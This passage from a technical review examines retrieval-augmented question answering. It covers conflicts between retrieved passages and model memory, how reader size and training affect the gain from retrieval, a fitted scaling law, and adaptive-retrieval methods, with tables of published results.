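Instruction-following can't explain the EchoQA results, though. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for half the questions with irrelevant passages even though the prompt instructed it to use its own knowledge. Cheng, Pan and colleagues suggest that models have learned to defer to any text in the prompt. Removing the word "only" from a prompt may therefore recover some of the lost answers but not all of them.

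Relying on the passages also made Fasolino's reader vulnerable to false text. When one, two or three passages were edited to include a false value, it no longer answered correctly 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% of the questions it had got right with clean passages. It repeated the false value in only 11% to 24% of all runs and declined to answer in many others. More than half of the answers that repeated a false value also declined to commit to it, so a refusal doesn't show that the model had detected the error.

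The six-point gap is uncertain because the experiment used one small model and 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, and the closed-book prompt had to be worded differently. The unanimous refusals are harder to explain by chance, but another model might not follow the same instruction so strictly.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if it follows from the passages and correct if it is true. Faithful and correct answers are the same as long as the passages are true and complete. When they aren't, a single score can't reward both, and the right answer depends on what the user is asking. If a leaflet misprints the maximum dose, for example, "What maximum dose does this leaflet give?" and "What is the maximum dose?" have different right answers.

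In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested whether models can switch between relying on a passage and relying on memory. They collected questions with two documented answers and identified which one each model believed. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that flying boulders carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one would attribute them to an alien dance party.

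When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its memory. So the model was less likely to answer from the source the task required when its memory and the passage conflicted. The conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy out a sentence.

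The 33.7% shows how poorly the model kept to one source when asked to. It isn't a rate of factual error, because real sources support both answers to these questions.

An earlier version of the paper, *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), reached a different conclusion about plausibility. It tested three 7-billion-parameter models and found that implausible passages did the most damage, even when the models were supposed to answer from memory. When the models read an agreeing and a contradicting passage together and had to report both answers, they scored at least 10% higher if the contradiction was plausible. In the 2026 version, all six models scored higher with the implausible contradiction, by 1.8 to 13.2 points. The 2026 version scores this task by F1 instead of accuracy, which may account for some of the reversal.

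The newer result for answers from memory is consistent with *ClashEval*, which found that models were more likely to reject a passage's value when it was far from their own answer. It is still unclear how plausibility affects a model's answer when two passages disagree.

*Task Matters* also shows that adding an explanation of why the passage contradicts the model's belief helped when the model had to rely on the passage, but hurt when it had to rely on memory. Repeating the passage several times helped about as much and did less harm when the model had to rely on memory. But when the models had to report both answers, repetition raised the share of errors that gave only the passage's answer from 23.1% to 48.1%.

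According to *Task Matters*, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models update wrong answers more reliably with real documents than synthetic tests suggest. However, a model was more likely to keep its old answer if the document mentioned that answer anywhere. Pages about changed facts often do mention the old answer. For example, an article announcing a new chief executive will usually name the previous one.

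The same conflict affects models that grade answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave GPT-4o a reference answer and a response, and asked it only whether the two matched. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response also said yes, but it repeated advice from a false passage to apply motor oil to the tooth. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

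Few people would want that response from a medical assistant, but as a grade for agreement with the reference it was wrong. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.90 between the humans. Scores from a grading model may therefore be least reliable in experiments on knowledge conflict, where the expected answer is often false.

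### How the two answers compete inside the model

All the readers in these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for every token in its prompt, and each layer adds to those vectors. Attention heads, small units within a layer, carry information from one token's vector to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

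A remembered answer and a copied one compete through the same final scores. With the altered passage about the First World War, attention heads that draw on the word "Taiwan" can raise that word's score, while other parts of the network respond to the subject of the question and raise the score of "Germany". The model then favours the answer with the higher total.

A simplified calculation links this to *ClashEval*'s findings. Let $P_m$ be the closed-book probability of the remembered answer and $P_c$ that of the answer in the passage. Scores become probabilities through an exponential function, so if the passage adds $b$ to the score of its own answer and changes nothing else, its answer becomes the likelier one when

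$$b > \ln\frac{P_m}{P_c}$$

Suppose the model gives its remembered answer a probability of 90% and a believable alternative 1%. The passage then has to add 4.5 to the alternative's score to make it as likely as the remembered answer. If the remembered answer has a probability of only 30%, adding 3.4 is enough. If the remembered answer has a probability of 90% but the alternative is absurd, with a probability of one in a million, the passage has to add 13.7. Overrides should therefore be rarer when the remembered answer is more probable or the passage is less plausible, as Wu and colleagues found. The calculation explains only the direction of these effects, because real answers often have several tokens and a passage changes many scores at once.

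The calculation also suggests why it helps to have a model state its own knowledge first. This puts the remembered answer in the prompt, where attention heads that copy from the prompt can support it too. The supporting passages in Xie and colleagues' experiment may have worked the same way.

A conflict between a passage and the model's memory can also lower the model's confidence in its answer. When Longpre and colleagues tested their reader on questions from its training set, it was more confident with the original passage than with the altered one in 74% of cases. A system could use such a drop as a warning, although the drop would not show whether the passage or the memory was wrong.

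*Task Matters* describes two experiments that intervened on individual heads. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found that some heads specialise in memory and others in context, and changed a model's behaviour by removing or adjusting the heads that cause conflicts. Gaotang Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, used a two-step procedure that concentrates on either the memory heads or the context heads.

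These interventions change how much a model relies on the passage or its memory, without determining which is correct. Weakening the context heads should help a model keep "Germany" when the passage is false, but also make it more likely to keep an outdated name when the passage is right.

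## How the reader's size and training change the result

Larger readers usually store more facts and make better use of passages. Storing more facts reduces the gain from retrieval, because passages have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to turn wrong. Better use of passages increases the gain, because the reader corrects more of its errors and loses fewer of its right answers.

In the formula for the net change in accuracy, $\Delta = (1-C)\,g - C\,l$, better memory raises the closed-book accuracy $C$, while better reading raises the correction rate $g$ and lowers the loss rate $l$. This table uses invented numbers to show how these effects can combine.

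| Reader | Closed-book accuracy | Correction rate | Loss rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10% | 15% | 50% | +8.5 |
| Small | 25% | 40% | 30% | +22.5 |
| Medium | 45% | 50% | 20% | +18.5 |
| Large | 70% | 55% | 10% | +9.5 |

The gain is largest for mid-sized readers, because the tiny reader makes the most errors but can't get much out of the passages, and the large reader uses passages best but has few errors left to correct. The size at which the gain peaks depends on the questions. If they are so obscure that even large readers rarely know the answers, $C$ stays low and the gain can keep growing with size. On PopQA, which also covers popular subjects, larger models needed retrieval less often.

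An experiment can easily miss the peak in the gain from retrieval. The gain will only fall as size increases if even the smallest reader tested uses passages well, and it may only rise if the largest is still small.

### Tests in which the smallest readers gained most

In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five models 500 questions from each of three datasets, first closed-book and then with ten Wikipedia passages from a dense retriever. The table gives exact-match scores without and with the passages.

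| Reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 11.2 → 35.2 | 36.2 → 57.4 | 10.8 → 23.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 16.6 → 33.4 | 48.8 → 58.6 | 11.4 → 21.6 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 27.2 → 39.0 | 65.2 → 69.6 | 18.4 → 26.8 |
| ChatGPT | 33.4 → 39.4 | 69.0 → 66.2 | 20.8 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4 | 34.6 → 43.6 | 75.8 → 69.0 | 28.6 → 31.8 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models gained most from retrieval on all three question sets. GPT-4 lost 6.8 points on TriviaQA, where it already answered three quarters of the questions correctly without retrieval. ChatGPT lost less there, and with only 500 questions its loss could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues read the answers that had gone from right to wrong and found that these two models had often copied wrong details from the passages.

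The five models differ in much more than size, and the OpenAI models received a different prompt from the other two. Comparing models within one family isolates the effect of size better. Among Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the smallest again gained the most.

Ren and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with ten that all contained the right answer. The five models then scored between 47.8% and 53.6% on Natural Questions, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 23 points closed-book. With good passages and simple questions, a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore answer nearly as well as GPT-4. Ten random passages, by contrast, left GPT-4's score almost unchanged at 34.4% but lowered ChatGPT's from 33.4% to 24.8% and Llama 2's from 16.6% to 13.2%.

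*RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader document collection, with 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, books, code and Wikipedia. Seven readers received five passages per question. The table shows the change in points on *MMLU*, the multiple-choice exam, by subject group.

| Reader | Science and mathematics | Social sciences | Humanities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
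| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | +8.9 | +10.0 | +3.4 | +8.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +6.1 | +10.4 | +3.8 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +1.7 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that retrieval mainly helps smaller models, but size is only part of the explanation. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained far less from retrieval than the Llama model twice its size. It also scored higher without retrieved documents, at 76.1% in the social sciences compared with 59.8% for the Llama. A reader's training can matter more than its size because training determines how much of the exam it can answer without retrieval. In three of the four subject groups, the larger Llama gained more than the smaller one, which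 is consistent with the gain from retrieval peaking above 3 billion parameters in that family.

The paper reports relative gains, which make the difference between small and large readers look bigger than it is in percentage points. In science and mathematics, the smallest Llama gained 8.9 points, which is a relative gain of 22.9% because its closed-book score was only 38.8%.

SimpleQA was the main exception to the pattern. Larger models still benefited from retrieval on its factual questions, many of which they could not answer from memory.

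### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

An average gain doesn't show whether the reader's size changes the correction rate, the loss rate or both. In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) measured the two rates separately for models that handle images as well as text. Their benchmark has more than 80,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures from many cultures, such as which dish a photograph shows. They tested 11 models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, with and without five retrieved passages, and had another model score the passages for relevance.

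One measure, correctness retention, is one minus the loss rate. On *CVQA*, a question set covering ten cultural topics, the models kept only 40% to 60% of their right answers when the passages scored below 2 for relevance. With the most relevant passages, they kept 95% to 100%. The correction rate also rose with relevance but reached only 80% to 90%, and it varied more between models.

The largest models, such as Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, kept more of their right answers than smaller models did, but often corrected fewer of their wrong ones, even with good passages. Anugraha and colleagues infer that larger models have stronger prior beliefs, which are harder to change with either good or bad passages.

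Another possible explanation for why large models correct fewer errors is that their errors are mostly on hard questions, while a small model's errors include many easy ones that almost any reader could fix with a passage. Sorting the passages by relevance doesn't remove this difference. A fairer test would compare the models on questions that all of them missed.

Poor passages tend to hurt a strong reader because it has more right answers to lose than errors to correct. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters answered 74.3% of the *CVQA* questions correctly without retrieval. For passages to help, the share of its errors that they correct must be at least 2.9 times the share of its right answers that they turn wrong. If the model kept 95% of its right answers, correcting 15% of its errors would be enough. If it kept only 60%, it would lose more answers than it could gain by correcting every error.

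The overall scores fit this calculation. When the system captioned each picture and searched with the caption, the retrieved passages hurt models of every size. Searching with the picture and the question together helped small models, but the largest ones did as well or better without retrieval. Models trained to reason before answering continued to benefit from retrieval at larger sizes than other models did.

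Neither size nor multilingual training made the models good at reading passages in languages with little training text. Translating helpful context from English into these languages lowered accuracy by as much as 32.4% for Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters and 28.8% for Pangea, a model trained on text from many languages and cultures. Smaller models generally lost less accuracy, apparently because they tended to switch back to English.

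### The case for mid-sized readers

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a larger document collection can make up for a smaller reader. They divided 264 million English web pages into 12 equal parts and searched one to 12 of them. Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each received the eight best extracts. They tested the models on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

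They conclude that mid-sized readers tend to gain most from more documents. One piece of evidence is how many parts of a collection a reader needs to match the next larger reader using only one part. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needed six parts to match the 1.7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, and ten on TriviaQA. The 4-billion-parameter model needed only two parts on either dataset to match the 8-billion-parameter model.

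When searching one part of the collection, the two smallest models were 7.1 points apart on Natural Questions, but the 4-billion and 8-billion models were only 1.8 points apart, so a small improvement was enough for the 4-billion model to match the 8-billion model. The next table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions, followed by the gains from searching 12 parts instead of one on all three sets.

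| Reader | One part | 12 parts | Gain, Natural Questions | Gain, TriviaQA | Gain, WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.7 | 25.1 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 31.3 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 billion | 28.5 | 34.9 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 billion | 30.2 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 billion | 32.5 | 37.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 1.5 |

By this measure, the smallest reader gained most on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and tied for the largest gain on WebQuestions.

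The other evidence is the utilization ratio, which divides the correction rate by the share of questions whose answer appears in the extracts. It was highest for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models, at nearly 42% on Natural Questions, and lower for the 14-billion model. This may not mean that mid-sized models read best, because, as the ratio is defined, the correction rate covers only the questions the reader missed closed-book, while the share with an answer in the extracts covers all questions.

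Search probably also does badly on the questions a large reader misses, as it did for GPT-3 on PopQA. If so, the ratio understates how well the largest model reads. The study is better evidence that more documents help readers of every size than that mid-sized readers benefit most.

The practical argument for a larger collection is that searching takes far less computation than running the reader. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one part of the collection takes about 7 million arithmetic operations per question, while running even the smallest reader takes 1.7 trillion. Their estimate excludes building and storing the search index.

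### A scaling law for training text and retrieved text

These comparisons used existing models, whose developers had already decided how to train them. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models for *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, so they could vary size and training text independently. They built models at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the open model OLMo 2, and trained them on up to 100 billion tokens of web text.

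They then built datastores of documents from the same source, containing up to 20 billion tokens. Each smaller datastore was part of the next larger one, so the datastores differed mainly in size. For each question, the model received the five best extracts, each of up to 900 tokens.

Their main measure is the perplexity of the right answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every character, and higher values mean that it found the answer less likely. For a model with $n$ billion parameters, $d$ billion tokens of training text and a datastore of $r$ billion tokens, they fitted a law equivalent to

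$$L = P-\frac{K\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,t^{\zeta}}$$

where $L$ is the predicted perplexity, $t=d/(10n)$ is the amount of training text per parameter in units of ten tokens, and $P$ is the perplexity without retrieval:

$$P=\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{d^{\beta}}+L_0$$

Each part has a separate role:

- The term with $A$ is the perplexity due to limited size. It shrinks as the model grows, faster if $\alpha$ is large.
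- The term with $B$ is the perplexity due to limited training text, and $\beta$ sets how fast more text reduces it.
- $L_0$ is the level that remains however large the model and its training text become.
- $K$ sets the overall strength of retrieval.
- $\delta$ describes how the gain changes with size. If it is positive, smaller models gain more.
- $\zeta$ describes how the gain changes with training text per parameter. If it is positive, lightly trained models gain more.
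- The logarithm makes each further addition to the datastore worth less than the one before, and $\eta$ sets how early this begins.

On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. With the same datastore and the same training text per parameter, a model ten times larger therefore gets only about 25% as much reduction in perplexity. Ten times as much training text per parameter cuts the reduction to about 55% of its original size. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine question sets. The exceptions were *CommonsenseQA* and *StrategyQA*, which depend more on reasoning.

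The law's average error was 6.3% on results it had not been fitted to. When Singh and colleagues left out one model size and predicted its results from the others, the error was 11%, mostly because the law did badly on the 30-million-parameter model.

### How much text, and whether it has to be new

Singh and colleagues tested datastores with up to 20 tokens per parameter, but one token per parameter, such as a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model, gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed. The fitted law also puts most of the gain in small datastores. The best value of $\eta$ hit the upper limit of a million on every question set, which puts about 82% of the gain from a 20-billion-token datastore in its first billion tokens.

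A question-answering system may still need more than one token of documents per parameter. The datastores were random samples of the web, and Singh and colleagues noticed that the extracts for factual questions often had the right topic without stating the answer. Such extracts can make the right answer more probable, and a small datastore can supply plenty of them, but finding the page that states a particular fact takes a larger collection. Ning and colleagues started with 22 million pages, and accuracy kept rising until the collection was about five times as large.

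Singh and colleagues also built datastores from text that the models had already seen in training. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, this text improved results 72% to 92% as much as unseen text did. So most of the benefit came from having the text in the prompt rather than from new information. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they fail to recall.

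The extra benefit of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and nearly disappeared with more training. Web pages repeat one another, so a heavily trained model's training data probably contained much of the "unseen" information from other pages. The result would not apply to events after a model's knowledge cutoff.

Below about five training tokens per parameter, text reduced perplexity more when used for training than when added to the datastore. Above that ratio, each datastore token reduced perplexity as much as several more training tokens would have. By then, more training was helping less and less, so the total gain from retrieval could still be modest.

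### Why small models gain in likelihood and larger ones in accuracy

When Singh and colleagues measured the error rate instead of perplexity, the effect of size reversed. On all six multiple-choice sets with stable results, larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. On *ARC-Easy*, a set of school science questions, retrieval lowered perplexity only about 79% as much when models had ten times as much training text per parameter, but it lowered errors roughly three times as much.

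An invented example with two answer options shows how this can happen. The perplexities assume an answer of five characters.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Perplexity of the right answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% → 4% | 5% → 20% | 2.51 → 1.90 | wrong → wrong |
| Larger | 30% → 36% | 33% → 33% | 1.27 → 1.23 | wrong → right |

The passages make the right answer four times as likely for the small model, and its perplexity falls sharply. But they increase the wrong answer's probability just as much, perhaps because both options fit the topic, so the model's choice stays the same. The larger model's perplexity hardly changes, yet the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one.

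Singh and colleagues tested where the reversal begins by using a third measure, which compares the probabilities of all the options without choosing one. On five of the six sets, its results agreed with the error rate. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the measure includes the competing answers. For small models, passages seem to make the right answer more likely without separating it well from the alternatives. The experiments do not show what inside the model causes this.

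These accuracy results are the best evidence for the rising side of the peak, but only for multiple-choice questions and models with up to 3 billion parameters. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, exact-match scores barely moved, so the law does not describe accuracy on those benchmarks. Retrieval did correct some answers. One model, asked when anyone was last on the moon, answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 when given extracts about the Apollo missions.

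### Small readers that seemed unable to use a passage

Pandey (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*. Pandey tested five readers with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Four of the readers stored each weight in 4 bits to save memory. The readers received passages from a dense retriever in one condition and an "oracle" passage containing the reference answer in the other. The collection had such a passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions.

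The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on those 756 questions. The net changes for oracle passages at the two smaller sizes are calculated from Pandey's other figures.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Correction rate, dense retrieval | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Loss rate, dense retrieval | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
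| Net change, dense retrieval | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Correction rate, oracle passages | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Loss rate, oracle passages | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Net change, oracle passages | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

Dense retrieval lowered the accuracy of every reader. Oracle passages raised accuracy at three model sizes, but only by four to five points. The 360-million-parameter model, SmolLM2, answered nothing correctly with either kind of passage. Pandey concludes that small readers fail mainly because they can't use passages, and that better search would not solve this.

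The 14.6% is hard to reconcile with other results. Amiraz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 82.4% of the questions correctly when given the gold passage. Several differences between the two experiments could contribute to the gap.

Part of the difference arises because the 14.6% covers only questions that the reader missed closed-book. Over all 756 questions, Pandey's figures imply a score of 22.7%. The reader corrected more of its errors on the multi-step questions from HotpotQA (16.9%) than on Natural Questions (12.5%), so the multi-step questions don't explain the rest of the difference.

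Strict scoring explains a little more. For example, exact match rejected a full sentence that correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. Accepting such answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. It might also lower the loss rate, because a reader that gives a bare name from memory but a full sentence with a passage is counted as having lost the answer. But other small readers scored far higher under the same rule. Ren and colleagues' two 7-billion-parameter models reached about 48% exact match with passages chosen because they contained the answer. In Repantis and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 51.5% with a gold extract.

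The 4-bit weights did not cause the net loss from ordinary retrieval. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Pandey ran at full precision, also did worse with dense retrieval, falling from 24.0% without passages to 17.5%. Pandey did not test oracle passages at full precision, so the effect of the 4-bit weights on the 14.6% result is less certain. A large effect seems unlikely, because Fasolino's compressed version of Llama 3.1 answered 77.6% of its questions correctly with clean passages.

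The small document collection is a more likely cause of the net loss. It held 500,000 passages from about 2% of Wikipedia's articles, so the article that answers a question was usually missing. The retriever's top five passages contained the reference answer for only 28.2% of questions in Natural Questions and 20.8% in HotpotQA. A reader that mostly receives useless passages is likely to lose accuracy, even if it reads good ones well.

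The size of the collection also casts doubt on the oracle passages. A random 2% of Wikipedia has a 1 in 50 chance of containing any given article, yet Pandey found a passage with the reference answer for 75.6% of the questions. Many of these matches must be accidental. If the answer is "Denmark", a passage about Denmark's football team would count as a match even if the question asks where Jutland is.

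The retriever's results support this suspicion. Its top 20 passages contained the reference answer for 38.2% of the questions from Natural Questions and 30.6% of those from HotpotQA, or about 344 of the 1,000 questions. So for at least 412 of the 756 oracle questions, no passage with the answer ranked in the top 20. If the passages really answered the questions, a good retriever should have ranked them highly in such a small collection.

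Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be accidental, and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by at most one point. But if more than half of the matches are accidental, dropping 15% leaves most of the accidental ones in place.

If some matches were accidental, some of the recorded failures would also be reasonable responses. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3-billion-parameter reader answered that the context didn't make this clear. That response is right if the passage mentions Andrew Lloyd Webber only in some other connection. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter reader's failures. In another 61%, its answer had nothing in common with the passage, as one would expect if the passage didn't help.

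Accidental matches are probably the main reason for the low score, but this is an inference. Confirming it would require reading the oracle passages or repeating the test with gold passages chosen by people.

One result supports Pandey's view that even relevant text can harm a small reader. In a pilot with 200 questions, the retrieved passages contained the reference answer for about 70. On those, the 3-billion-parameter reader scored 27.1% with the passages and 37.1% without them. Telling it to rely on its own knowledge when the passages didn't help raised its score with the passages only to 28.6%. But the 10-point drop amounts to only about seven answers, and exact-match scoring may account for some of it.

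### Frontier readers

The developers of the strongest models don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't plot the gain from retrieval against model size, but they can compare cheaper models with more capable ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Wysa, a company that runs a mental health chatbot. Six models sorted 1,680 messages into categories such as panic attack, trauma and no risk. Retrieval added similar messages that therapists had already labelled to the models' input.

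The published counts allow a calculation of both rates for each model.

| Reader | Accuracy without retrieval | Correction rate | Loss rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.3% | 61.6% | 15.3% | +24.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 44.1% | 6.8% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 45.9% | 5.9% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 46.5% | 14.4% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1% | 41.8% | 6.7% | +3.9 |
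| GPT-5 mini | 78.5% | 31.5% | 6.6% | +1.6 |

The weakest model gained the most, mainly because it had the most errors to correct. Even with Claude Sonnet 4's rates of correcting wrong answers and losing right ones, it would have gained about 21 points, compared with Claude's 6.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was nearly unchanged because a large gain and a large loss almost cancelled out. With retrieval, it recognised 86.1% of the panic attacks, up from 56.3%, but correctly cleared only 75.2% of the harmless messages, down from 90.1%. Neither its overall change in accuracy nor GPT-5 mini's was statistically significant.

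This was a classification task, and the retrieved text was labelled examples instead of documents with facts. The results are therefore more useful for showing how the two rates combine than for predicting gains on factual questions.

On factual questions, capable models can still gain a great deal from retrieved documents when they don't know the answers, as GPT-5 did on *IRB*, but they gain little when they already know most of them, as with GPT-5.4 on fusion physics.

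It is less clear whether the strongest models resist correction, as Anugraha and colleagues suspect large image-reading models do. *ClashEval* found little evidence of this, since its six models seldom kept a wrong answer from memory when the passage was right. But those models date from 2024, and the passages stated the answers plainly. A better test would give models of several sizes from one current family the same questions and passages, then compare how often each model corrects its answer on the questions that all of them missed without the passages.

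## Methods for using passages only when they help

On PopQA, always choosing the better of GPT-3's answers with and without retrieved passages would have scored ten points more than retrieving for every question. Developers have tried to achieve this gain with methods that act before the search, between the search and the answer, while the model writes its answer, or during training. Methods that act before the search can avoid unnecessary searches, but they can't use the passages to determine whether they would help.

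### Searching only when the model seems unsure

The popularity threshold judges a question by its subject. Confidence-based retrieval judges it by the reader's behaviour. The reader first answers closed-book, and the system searches only if the answer looks uncertain. To find out, the system can ask the reader how sure it is, or calculate a measure from the reader's probabilities. One common measure is entropy. If the reader gives each possible next token $w$ the probability $p_w$, the entropy at that position is

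$$H=-\sum_w p_w \ln p_w$$

This measure of uncertainty is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Averaging it over the answer's tokens gives one number per question. Other measures compare several sampled answers and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty.

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 27 such measures and eight more complex systems, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the reader and BM25 as the retriever. For each measure, they trained a classifier that used its value to decide whether to search. The table compares the two fixed policies with the best measure for each question set. Scores are the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer.

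| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best confidence measure | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 81% |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 28% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 98% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 99% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 99% |

The best measure beat both fixed policies on five of the six sets, but only by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Even these margins overstate the benefit, because they come from picking the best of 27 measures separately for each set, and each set had only 500 test questions. TriviaQA gained most because BM25's passages lowered the reader's accuracy there on average, so skipping a search often preserved a right answer.

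Measuring confidence also takes extra computation, because the reader has to write a closed-book answer first and then run again on every question that needs a search. On HotpotQA, the system retrieved passages for 99% of the questions, so it ran the reader about twice as often as a system that always retrieves, and it scored 0.4 points higher.

The elaborate systems use far more computation. DRAGIN, which searches when the reader assigns a low probability to an important word, needed about four runs of the model and two searches per question to score 66.6% on TriviaQA. One version of Rowen, which checks for disagreement between English and Chinese answers and between models, ran language models 53 to 80 times per question. DRAGIN scored 45.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, clearly better than the simple measures. But its decisions to search poorly predicted which questions the reader could answer without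 retrieved passages, so the gain probably came from searching more often.

### Why confident errors get through

A confidence measure describes how the reader spreads its probability across answers, but doesn't directly measure whether the most probable answer is true. Suppose a reader gives "Florenz Ziegfeld" a probability of 95% as the producer of *The Cocoanuts* and one other name 5%. If each name is a single token, the entropy is about 0.2. A reader that gave 95% to the right name, Walter Wanger, would have the same entropy, so the system would skip the search in both cases. Sampling 20 answers doesn't expose the error either, because about 19 of them would be Ziegfeld. If the system asks the reader whether it is sure, the same weights that produced the mistake also produce the reply.

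The harm from skipping a search depends on how good the retrieved passages would have been. Skipping the search for a group of questions raises accuracy only if the reader's closed-book accuracy on that group is above the break-even point, which was about 47% for GPT-3 on PopQA and between 87% and 96% for GPT-5 on *IRB*. If each model were right about 85% of the time when confident, with its usual correction and loss rates on those questions, skipping the search would help GPT-3 and hurt GPT-5. As retrieval improves, a confidence rule has to catch more of the reader's errors to avoid lowering accuracy, although it can still save money.

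### Sorting questions by how much searching they need

A system can also train a separate model to judge the question. Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, trained a classifier with 770 million parameters to choose between no search, one search and repeated searches. They created its training labels automatically:

1. The reader answers each training question in all three ways.
2. The question's label is the cheapest way that gave the right answer.
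3. If all three failed, the label depends on where the question came from. Questions from simple sets get the label for one search, and those from multi-step sets get the label for repeated searches.

The table gives average results over the three simple and three multi-step sets that Moskvoretskii and colleagues later used. The perfect chooser always picks the right label. Accuracy is again the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer.

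| Policy | Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters: accuracy | Search steps | GPT-3.5: accuracy | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 16.0 | 0 | 44.3 | 0 |
| Always search once | 38.9 | 1 | 45.3 | 1 |
| Popularity threshold | 26.7 | 0.50 | 45.3 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 42.1 | 2.17 | 49.0 | 1.03 |
| Always search repeatedly | 43.7 | 4.69 | 49.7 | 2.81 |
| Perfect chooser | 49.9 | 1.28 | 58.6 | 0.50 |

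With GPT-3.5, Adaptive-RAG scored within a point of always searching repeatedly, in less than half the time. But it scored only 3.7 points higher than a single search, while a perfect chooser would score 13.3 points higher. The perfect chooser's score is a little too high a target, because a model given three attempts at a question will sometimes be right by luck, and the perfect chooser gets credit for those answers.

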